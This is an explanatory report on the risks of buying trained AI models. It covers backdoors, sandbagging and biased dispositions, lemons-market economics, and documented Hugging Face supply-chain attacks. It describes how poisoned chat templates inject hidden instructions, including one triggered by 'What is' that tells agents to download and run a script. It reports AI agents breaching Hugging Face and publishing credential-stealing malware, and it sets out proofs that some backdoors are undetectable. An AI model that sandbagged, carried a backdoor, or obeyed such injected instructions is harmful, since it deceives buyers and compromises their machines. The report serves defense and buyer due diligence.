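# Buying Trained AI Models with Hidden Behaviors: Detection, Certification, Warranties and Catalogs

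## Background: what is sold, what can be hidden, and why it matters for price

A trained AI model is a file or set of files containing numbers, called weights, that a developer produced by training. The weights determine how the model responds to any input, such as which word it puts next, which scan it marks as a tumor, or which network traffic it flags as an attack. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can work out its full behavior by reading them the way a programmer reads source code. A buyer learns about a model mostly by running it, which shows only how it responds to the inputs someone thought to try.

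Hidden behavior is anything a model does that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. It is a problem for buyers, who may come to rely on a faulty model, and for honest sellers, who may have to sell sound models at the price of tainted ones because buyers can't tell them apart. Economists have studied the sellers' problem since 1970, mostly with used cars and insurance in mind, and much of what they found applies to AI models.

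### What a buyer receives

The largest public source of models is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can post a model for others to download. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted about 2.67 million public model repositories there on February 28, 2026. A repository is a folder, and the weights take up most of its space. It usually also contains a configuration file with the settings that software needs to load the weights, sometimes program code, and a document called the model card. The card is entirely the uploader's own account. It describes what the model is for and how to run it, and its header lists details such as the license and the training datasets.

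The cards are often short. Wu and colleagues compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that the median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Card length was the strongest of the features they used to predict popularity. Long cards don't necessarily attract users, since developers with many users have reason to write more. None of their 31 features concerned hidden behavior, and someone passing off a bad model can write a long card too. Most buyers also can't rely on other users to have vetted a model. Of the 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to hold a real model, only about 7% had two or more likes. Likes undercount users, but there is little sign that anyone has examined most of these models closely.

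A company can get a model in several ways. It can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download for free and run. It can license weights, paying to run them on its own machines under a contract. It can commission fine-tuning, in which a contractor trains an existing model further on the company's material and hands over the altered weights. Or it can go through a cloud provider's store, which lists models from many suppliers and rents out the computers to run them, so the company may never hold the weights. A licensee or fine-tuning client has a named company to complain to, while someone who downloads a free model may have only an account name.

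The account that posts a model is often not the developer's. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a growing layer of intermediaries. They take a well-known model, quantize it (store the weights at lower precision to make it smaller and cheaper to run), fine-tune it or repackage it, and post the result. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the last year of the data, and users with no affiliation accounted for 33.8%. Buyers also came to see less of what went into the models. The share of downloads that went to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

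A model that is free to download still has a price: the buyer gives up staff time to test it and build it into other systems, money for hosting or hardware, and the benefits of whatever it would have chosen instead. The developer gains adoption, which can lead to hosting income, support contracts and reputation. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in an experiment, treating the price of handing a decision to an AI system as what a person would have earned, on average, by deciding alone. A fall in the price of a free model means fewer adopters, or adopters who are willing to put less work into using it.

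### Three kinds of hidden behavior

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a program run by the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a model that monitors a computer network for intruders. An attacker tampers with its training data so that the model classifies traffic containing a certain hidden pattern as harmless. A bank that buys this model and tests it on a thousand recorded attacks may find that it catches every one, because none of them contains the pattern. The test is a good measure of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

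Sandbagging means performing below true ability when tested. Suppose a company is buying a model for its public help desk and wants to be sure that strangers cannot use it to break into computers. The company tests the model on finding flaws in software, and the model gets most of the answers wrong. Months later, a user pastes in a real program and the model finds its flaw at once. The defect is that the model has an ability the buyer's test results suggested it lacked.

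A misaligned disposition is a standing tendency to act against what the buyer or the public was led to expect. An example is a purchasing assistant that is sold as neutral but favors one supplier whenever two offers are close. This bias needs no trigger and is the same in tests as in use. Each recommendation is easy to defend, so the bias would show only in a tally of thousands of them.

A model can have more than one of these hidden behaviors. For instance, it might conceal an ability (sandbagging) until it receives a phrase known to one person (a backdoor). In this report, a tainted model has at least one hidden behavior that a buyer would object to, and a sound model has none.

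### What a buyer can judge, and when

Economists classify products by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothing, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before the sale, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

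*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two meanings the term has since acquired. In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs and depends on an expert who does. After a repair, for example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it. The paper's examples are organic food and tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins.

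A model with a backdoor that never fires is like the tuna. The buyer wants a model without a backdoor, but a backdoored model gives the same service as a sound one as long as the trigger never appears in an input. After five years of smooth operation, the buyer learns that the model is accurate but almost nothing about whether it has a backdoor.

A backdoor makes a model worth less at the time of sale, even if it never fires and so never does any harm. Similarly, a lock is worth less if a stranger has a key, even if he never uses it. The buyer has to pay before any outsider can tell whether the trigger will come, so the price should reflect that risk.

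The label fits individual qualities of a model better than the model as a whole. A buyer can inspect the file size and license terms before purchase, and can measure speed and accuracy on their own work during a trial or the first weeks of use. A hidden ability or a bias toward one supplier falls between an experience quality and a credence quality, because someone who keeps records and thinks to look may eventually find it.

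A buyer may not discover a backdoor even after it fires. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, point out that people have trouble tracing a bad result to a defect. Car owners can rarely say why their brakes wore out early, and patients can rarely say why they did badly in hospital. Similarly, a bank that finds an intruder in its network may blame a stolen password and keep trusting the model that let the intruder in. This weakens the usual market discipline, in which buyers who have had a bad experience stay away and warn others. For the same reason, Dranove and Jin note, demand for outside information about quality is usually stronger for credence goods.

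*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the market for hosted language models. It also notes that many smaller providers have less reputation to lose. The paper is about billing, but small providers have a weak incentive to be careful about hidden behavior for the same reason.

### How tainted models lower the price of sound ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) takes used cars as its example. Someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but a buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality and therefore the price. When sellers' private knowledge of quality drives good products out of the market in this way, economists call it adverse selection.

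Now put models in place of cars, with invented numbers. A sound model is worth $100,000 to a buyer, and its seller will not part with it for less than $80,000. A tainted model is worth $20,000 to a buyer who knows what it is, and its seller wants $10,000. Each seller knows which kind it has. Buyers know only the share of sound models on offer, call it s, and they compete, so that they bid up to what a model is worth to them on average:

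offer = $100,000 × s + $20,000 × (1 − s) = $20,000 + $80,000 × s

Sound sellers stay only if the offer reaches $80,000, which requires s to be at least 75%.

| Share of sound models | Buyers' first offer | Sound sellers | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $92,000 | stay | $92,000 |
| 75% | $80,000 | just stay | $80,000 |
| 74% | $79,200 | leave | $20,000 |
| 60% | $68,000 | leave | $20,000 |

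At 60%, the offer of $68,000 is a fair price for the average model, but no seller of a sound model accepts it. Buyers can work out that any model still on sale must be tainted, so the price drops to $20,000.

In an example market of 100 models, 60 are sound and 40 are tainted. Selling a sound model would create $20,000 of value, the difference between what it is worth to the buyer and the least the seller would accept. None of the sound models sell, so $1.2 million is lost. The tainted models still sell and create $10,000 each, or $400,000 in total. The market therefore loses three quarters of the possible $1.6 million. Nobody is cheated, because everyone who buys a tainted model pays a tainted model's price.

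The market in the top row of the table, where 90% of models are sound, is less healthy than it looks. Every seller gets $92,000, whether the model is a sound one worth $100,000 or a tainted one worth $20,000. That is $12,000 above the sound seller's minimum and $82,000 above the tainted seller's. Akerlof observes that when buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mostly to the whole group of sellers, so each of them has a reason to offer something worse. If the market starts with 90 sound models and 10 tainted ones, adding 20 tainted models lowers the sound share to exactly 75%. Adding one more pushes the price below the sound sellers' $80,000 minimum, and they leave the market.

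Akerlof's own example has many grades of quality, and the result is harsher. Quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, owners offer only cars with x no higher than p, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so no car sells.

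The 60% and 75% figures are not estimates of how many real models are tainted. The threshold depends heavily on how much damage a tainted model can do, so even a rare defect can close a market if it is bad enough. Suppose a tainted model, instead of being worth $20,000, exposes the buyer to a break-in with an expected cost of $2 million. If one model in a hundred is tainted, the offer falls to $79,000, which is less than the seller of a sound model will accept.

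The same argument applies when the download is free, because the buyer still has to pay for testing, integration and hosting. If those cost $70,000 and a model with a 60% chance of being sound is worth $68,000 on average, the buyer won't use it, even though a sound model would have been worth $30,000 more than it cost. The developer of a sound model loses a user and cannot show from the file alone that the model is sound.

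Real buyers are less exact than this. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, which were right 15% of the time, while good systems were right 90% of the time. Most participants saw either no information about the systems or only an accuracy label.

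With six lemons, blind delegation paid worse than deciding alone, and with nine it paid much worse. Delegation fell gradually, from about 60% of decisions with three lemons to 48% with six and 33% with nine across both groups, rather than collapsing as Akerlof's logic predicts. Erlei and colleagues found that people who saw no information overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and that these beliefs barely improved with practice. So buyers may underuse a good market and stay in a bad one longer than the theory predicts.

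The accuracy labels raised earnings in the groups with three and six lemons by roughly one extra correct answer in every ten decisions, but made no detectable difference in the group with nine. A third of the lemons carried the high accuracy label, which matters to a buyer of models because a tainted model can also have an excellent accuracy score. Participants learned after every decision whether it had been right, which makes the AI systems experience goods, yet they still learned little about the market. A buyer of a model with a silent backdoor is in a worse position, because the backdoor gives no such feedback. Since prices were fixed, the experiment could not test whether sound sellers would leave the market.

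### What the seller knows

Adverse selection, strictly defined, requires a seller who knows more than the buyer. Having seen the training data or the results of unpublished tests is enough. Reese and colleagues note that organizations which take models from vendors or public repositories often have little or no view of the training data, so some information gap is common. Which remedies would help still depends heavily on how the defect got into the seller's model and whether the seller knows about it.

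The first case is a seller who knows of a defect it did not intend. The developer of the purchasing assistant runs its own tests, finds that the model favors one supplier, and ships it anyway. This seller is in the same position as Akerlof's used-car owner, so the numbers above apply unchanged. Sound sellers lack a way to set themselves apart, and anything that costs them less than it costs a tainted seller would work, such as an outside examination or a promise to pay if the model fails. The later discussion of warranties explains how such a promise works as a signal.

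Adverse selection also applies when the seller planted the defect, because he knows about it, but his incentives differ. The tainted seller in the example wanted $10,000, whereas someone who plants a backdoor to use later earns from using it and may be glad to give the model away. A falling price then drives out sellers of sound models but not the saboteur. He will also imitate any sign of quality that is easy to fake, and adjust to whatever buyers check. Akerlof divides the cost of dishonesty into the loss to the cheated buyer and the loss of the honest business it drives out, and both can be large with a planted backdoor. Disclosure rules do little against a seller who lies, and his promise to pay is worth only as much as the chance of later finding him and assets to collect. Buyers gain more from evidence of who trained the model and who has handled the file since, and from detection methods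 that still work when someone is trying to defeat them.

The seller may not know about a hidden behavior either. Outsiders may have poisoned the seller's training data, or an intermediary who quantizes a model may pass on a backdoor from the original without having looked for one. Some defects arise without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues describe natural Trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by learning a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut as he would a planted trigger.

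If seller and buyer are equally uninformed about defects, the lemons argument fails, as Akerlof showed. In the market with 60% sound models, a seller who does not know which kind it has will want at least the expected value, which is 60% of $80,000 plus 40% of $10,000, or $52,000. Buyers offer $68,000, so every model sells and the sales realize the full $1.6 million of possible gain. This requires both sides to assign the same probability to a defect. A developer who is certain, without evidence, that its model is clean will hold out for $80,000 and find no buyer, which looks to an outsider much like a lemons market.

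Even at a fair price, forty of the hundred buyers end up with a tainted model. They need better tests to learn what neither side yet knows. Meanwhile, they need some agreement with sellers about who bears the loss when a defect appears.

Testing can itself create the gap in knowledge. Suppose every seller in this last market runs an error-free test on its models. If they publish the results, sound models sell for $100,000 and tainted ones for $20,000. If each seller keeps its result private but buyers know it has one, sellers of sound models turn down $68,000 and the price falls to $20,000 again.

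## Checking the file and where it came from

Before testing how a model behaves, a buyer can check who published the files, whether they match what that publisher released, whether loading them runs program code, and what else comes with the weights. These checks take little effort and guard against the attacks researchers have caught so far, nearly all of which were ordinary malware packaged as a model. They don't reveal what a model learned in training.

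### Who published the file

Every repository on Hugging Face carries the name of the account that posted it, and a buyer who misreads the name may get a stranger's model. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. It altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and posted the result under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that the trick relied on a user's mistake, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators post under the real name. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the alteration. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done.

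Criminals have since used look-alike releases on a much larger scale. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a fake copy of a privacy tool from OpenAI. The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script that downloaded a data-stealing program onto Windows machines. The repository was among the top trending ones on Hugging Face when HiddenLayer identified the malware on May 7, 2026, and it had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

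A high download count is not good evidence that a model is safe, as the fake privacy filter shows, but many users treat it as a sign of safety, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German guide to a recent attack, recommends finding the right account by starting at the developer's own website and following its link to the model. For a model that someone else has quantized or repackaged, the guide suggests asking who is behind the account, how long it has been active, and whether anyone can retrace how the file was made. The main account in that attack was new and had already set up twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B.

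Confirming who published a model rules out simple impostors and gives the buyer someone to complain to. It doesn't help if a stranger has taken over an abandoned publisher name, or if the publisher doesn't know what is in its own model.

### Whether it is the file they published

A buyer can go to the right page and still receive the wrong file, for instance because someone broke into the site or altered a copy on another site. The usual check is to compute a hash of the download, a short string calculated from all the bytes in the file, and compare it with the hash the publisher gives. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, and the common methods are designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

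Hashes also help identify files already known to be bad. On November 29, 2026, KIberblick looked up the hash of a model on Ollama, another site for sharing models, and found without downloading the model that it exactly matched a malicious file Hugging Face had already taken down.

If the hash appears only on the page that hosts the file, an intruder who can replace the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who controls the host but lacks the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models this way. The publisher signs a list of hashes, one for each file in the model's folder. If anyone later changes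 one of those files, the check fails.

A break-in at the host is a realistic worry. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems. The company had seen no evidence that the attacker tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Buyers of unsigned models had to rely mostly on that statement, but anyone with a signed model and the publisher's public key could have checked whether the model had been altered since it was signed.

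In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an analysis for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel write that developers rarely sign their models and that a signature doesn't always cover the weights or the other software a model needs.

Quantization makes these checks harder. According to Fogel and colleagues, the intermediaries who quantize models mostly post them in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and other material into one file. Conversion changes the bytes, so the developer's hash and signature no longer match. The intermediary can sign the new file, but that shows only who made it, not whether the conversion was faithful. A company can instead download the developer's original weights, check them, and convert them itself.

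A valid signature shows only who signed the files and that they haven't changed since. Mithril Security could have put a valid signature on PoisonGPT under its own name.

### Whether loading the file runs code

Many models, especially older ones, come as pickle files. Pickle is a way of saving data in the programming language Python, and a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding that data. The software that loads the file carries out these instructions, which can include commands unrelated to the model. Opening a stranger's pickle file can therefore be as dangerous as running a stranger's program.

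Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous commands. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models that had passed the scan despite containing code that gave an outsider control of the machine that opened them, a technique it named nullifAI. An unusual compression format had probably kept the scanner from reading the files, but the company also found a deeper flaw. The scanner first checked that a file was intact, and stopped without searching for dangerous commands if the file was broken. Loading software runs the commands in order without checking the file first, so commands placed early in a broken file run before it reaches the damage.

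ReversingLabs found the two models because its product flags any model file that can start programs or open network connections. The models looked more like a test of the method than an attempt to reach many victims. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved its scanner.

Attackers kept using pickle files. Rapid7, another security company, found model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider operate the victim's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as Qwen2, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In place of real weights, it held a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that connected the victim's machine to the attacker's. When it was discovered on March 30, 2026, it had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Each of Hugging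 Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

The safetensors format removes this danger from the weights file. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of them, so it has no instructions to run. The loading software also rejects a file whose listed blocks don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end, as Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The GGUF format doesn't have this protection.

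None of this restricts what the numbers are. Huynh and Hardouin made PoisonGPT by using a published editing method to change one fact in a model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited numbers fit into the same blocks as the old ones, so a safetensors copy of PoisonGPT would be a valid file. Huynh and Hardouin also ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. They take this as a sign that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, but a test about toxic language was unlikely to catch an error about the moon landing. The result mainly shows that the edit left the rest of the model alone. Still, a buyer who doesn't know which fact someone has changed can't choose the right test either.

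A safe weights file may also come with an unsafe program. Some models need their own Python files to run, and the configuration file specifies where the loading software can find them. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used loading library, is supposed to run such files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting.

A campaign that began in September 2026 relied on users doing that. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, most of them disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, from seven accounts. Together they had more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by October 28 and contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. According to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), Hugging Face's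 automatic scans missed the threat because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was neither. Pluto's researchers discovered the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. The number of infected machines is unknown, since a download doesn't mean anyone ran the script.

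On November 24, 2026, JFrog, a company that helps Hugging Face scan uploads, reported that an AI agent had published a fake version of the language model Llama that stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it. JFrog could not identify who the agent was working for. The agent then tested the model on its own machine. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts that the program ran fourteen seconds after the upload and posted the agent's own keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights, and the site gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

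The fake Llama combined Python files, two malicious pickle files, and a booby-trapped chat template. PyTorch, which many developers use to build and load models, blocks the pickle files by default in version 2.6 and later. Leaving trust_remote_code off should have blocked the Python files.

For some months, though, a flaw in Transformers let an attacker run code through the configuration file alone, even with the setting off. Pluto Security disclosed it on June 4, 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026). A careful buyer therefore keeps the loading software up to date and first opens an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data. If nothing bad happens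 there, the buyer has learned something about the files but very little about how the model behaves.

### What travels with the weights

Most chat models come with a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives as input. The template marks which words came from the user and which from the model. It can also insert text that the user never sees.

An attacker can use the template to put a backdoor into a model whose weights are sound. Fogel and colleagues changed only the templates of eighteen ordinary models from seven families, so that a certain phrase in the user's message caused the template to add hidden instructions. When the phrase appeared, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. With other instructions, the models inserted web links of the attacker's choice more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the researchers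 found no measurable loss of quality. The files also passed all of Hugging Face's automatic scans.

Filters that check a user's message for hidden commands don't stop this attack, because the instructions are never in that message. Better models don't prevent it either, because the attack depends on the model following instructions. Fogel and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions reliably may also make the attack work more reliably.

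Criminals were using poisoned templates by November 2026. On November 26 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Malspark found five malicious models, posted by two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

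Three of the models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

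The other two models, from an account called Mir2k, made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the GGUF file that loading software ignores. The template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code that would start the trojan if a user copied and ran it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Loading the model did not start the trojan, and antivirus programs gave no warning. Such a trojan may escape notice partly because many language models' weights take up more than 2 gigabytes and, according to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than that.

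A template is readable, so it is much easier to check than weights. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 different templates, so most repositories use a template that many others share. A buyer can use software to compare the bundled template with the developer's original. This is safer than reading it through, because the backdoors in Fogel and colleagues' study added fewer than ten lines to templates that may run to hundreds. The buyer can also ignore the bundled template and supply a trusted one. Düzgün has published a free tool that searches GGUF files for suspicious templates and hidden bytes and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

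Some models also come with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the behavior of a larger model. A company might download a well-known model from its developer and an adapter for legal documents from someone else. The developer's signature would cover only the model. The adapter can change the model's behavior as much as fine-tuning can, so the buyer has to check the adapter's publisher, hash and format separately, and test the model and adapter together, since it will use them together.

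### Changes made after a file has been vetted

Mir2k uploaded its two models with clean templates on November 22 and 24. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k replaced the templates twice on November 26, about nine hours apart. Someone who checked the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong, but software that fetched the latest version two days later would have received the malicious one. Checking for hidden bytes would have exposed the trojan from the start, but an attacker can avoid that too by adding both the trojan and the malicious template later.

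The remedy is to approve one exact version. Hugging Face gives each saved state of a repository its own identifier, which a buyer can record along with the hash of each file. KIberblick recommends keeping the approved copy in the company's own storage, distributing only that copy, and repeating the checks for each new version. Fixes then don't arrive automatically either, so somebody has to watch for them.

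Hugging Face had disabled all five models by the end of November, but this didn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. People who downloaded the Mir2k files before November 26 have the trojan without the template that would start it. The copy that KIberblick found on Ollama had 173 downloads and was still available.

### How many attacks changed the weights

PoisonGPT was a demonstration that changed a model's weights to give it a hidden behavior. Seven campaigns on Hugging Face since the start of 2025 were not research demonstrations, and no one has reported finding a behavior planted in the weights in any of them.

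| Campaign | Found | Reach | What carried the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI | January 2025 | 2 repositories | Commands in pickle files |
| First fake Qwen2 | March 2026 | 108 downloads | Commands in a pickle file |
| Fake OpenAI privacy filter | May 2026 | Over 200,000 downloads | Separate script |
| Later fake Qwen2 models | Autumn 2026 | 31 repositories, over 32,000 downloads | Python files beside the model |
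| Fake Llama and its successor | November 2026 | 13 repositories, no known victim | Python files, pickle files, template |
| Mir2k | November 2026 | 2 repositories, 1,946 downloads | Template and a program attached to the weights file |
| timdedid | November 2026 | 3 repositories, 482 downloads | Template |

The trojans Rapid7 found also worked through pickle commands. In several of these cases, the malicious material was in the same file as the weights, or in a file disguised as a weights file, but it was separate from the weights.

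One explanation is that attackers have had no need to touch the weights. They can profit quickly from a stolen password or a mining program, while a planted behavior may have to wait for the right user and the right input. Another is that attacks on the weights exist but nobody has noticed them. The reports can't show which explanation is right, because the methods that uncovered these campaigns look for code, suspicious templates and extra bytes. Those methods would give the same result for a sound model and for one with a backdoor in its weights, so a clean result should not change a buyer's estimate of that risk. Finding such a backdoor requires examining the weights themselves or the model's behavior.

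Malspark's count of five in 3,273,389, or about one in 655,000, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of tainted models on the market. If that were the whole risk, a buyer who stood to lose $2 million from a break-in would face an expected loss of about $3 per model and could reasonably ignore it.

The figure is too low even for malware, at least for some buyers. All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or with similar terms, meaning someone had removed the original model's refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 such models on the site in July. Five in 6,500 is one in 1,300, which would raise the expected loss to about $1,500. The comparison is rough because the two counts are four months apart. Verma and Patel cite an older JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models,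 or at most one in 2,500. Such counts depend heavily on what the researchers search for and how much the site has already removed.

The number of victims is uncertain too. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in his title, but he acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and many who downloaded a Mir2k model will never have run the line of code it printed. But the count omits copies on other sites or shared within companies, and it was still rising when Malspark published. Faisal reported that it had reached 2,807 by November 28.

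## Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Researchers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a skilled attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights or the model's behavior will reveal. The proofs don't cover language models trained in the usual way. Several methods now find many of the backdoors that researchers plant in these models to test detection, but most of those backdoors are simple, with a fixed trigger and often a fixed response.

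### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants. What the bank can find out depends on whether it can only run the model (black-box access) or can also read the weights (white-box access).

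A bank with black-box access can only submit applications and see the model's answers, which isn't enough to find a well-hidden backdoor. The company can make the model check for a digital signature, which publishers use to sign files, and hide the signature in the fine details of an application. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Studying doctored applications doesn't help anyone make new ones. The construction works for any classifier, but the proof doesn't apply to a bank that can open the model file, where the parts of the model that perform the check might be visible.

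The white-box result is more surprising, though it covers fewer models. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in how it picks the random numbers that training starts from. Even if the bank receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no feasible computation can tell the model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and a simple method called random Fourier features. It assumes, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor.

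*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. It also strengthened the result by making backdoored models statistically so close to honestly trained ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell them apart.

In the loan example, a tiny change to the input reverses the decision, whereas their backdoor lets the trainer make a large change to the input that hardly affects the output. A system that compares photographs by the model's outputs could then accept a doctored picture as a match for the original.

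The key is a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, where n is the number of values in an input, such as the pixels of a picture. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, which reduces it to m values. An honest trainer draws every number in the table from a normal distribution. The cheating trainer picks z first, then draws each row of the table so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore leaves the first layer's output, and so the input to the later layers, almost unchanged.

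The table still looks random because honest tables have such lists too. For a random row and a given list, the chance that their product is smaller than κ√n is roughly κ, when κ is small. For all m rows together it is roughly κ^m. There are 2^n possible lists, so the expected number that work is about

2^n × κ^m

This reaches 1 when κ = 2^(−n/m). An honest table therefore very probably has a list about this good, but nobody can feasibly find it, whereas the cheating trainer has arranged to know one.

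The calculation also shows why the compression ratio n/m matters so much. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as the smallest difference in output that anyone without z can feasibly produce from two different inputs, divided by the largest difference that adding z can cause. It is at least about

2^(n/m) ÷ (β√(nm))

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n). Suppose a picture has a million pixels and the first layer reduces it to 10,000 values. The ratio is 100, so the strength is about 10^25 divided by β. The distance is about 0.1, so an inspector who receives one model, chosen by the toss of a coin, can guess whether it has the backdoor with a success rate of at most about 55%. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

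The theorem holds under three constraints. The first layer must compress its input with a table of random numbers that training never changes. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small model that classifies pictures of clothing. It compresses 784 pixels to 256 values and reaches about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for linear models. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem gives the cheating trainer little assurance of going unnoticed. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the secret list produced differences of around 10^−10, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. The statistical proof does not cover a backdoor that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that only infeasibly slow tests could detect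 it, but they leave this open.

Language models trained in the usual way don't meet these constraints. Text consists of discrete symbols, but a language model learns its first layer from data, and nothing keeps the later layers within the required limits. Even an ordinary classifier with ten labels would probably fail, because it has to compress again near the end. In 2024 other researchers published a construction that includes some language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it is far from practical, and even the honest models in it must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

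The theorems show that a skilled trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by altering the training data, the most common method in the research literature, would probably leave traces. So experiments are needed to determine how well inspection works for language models. But no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model.

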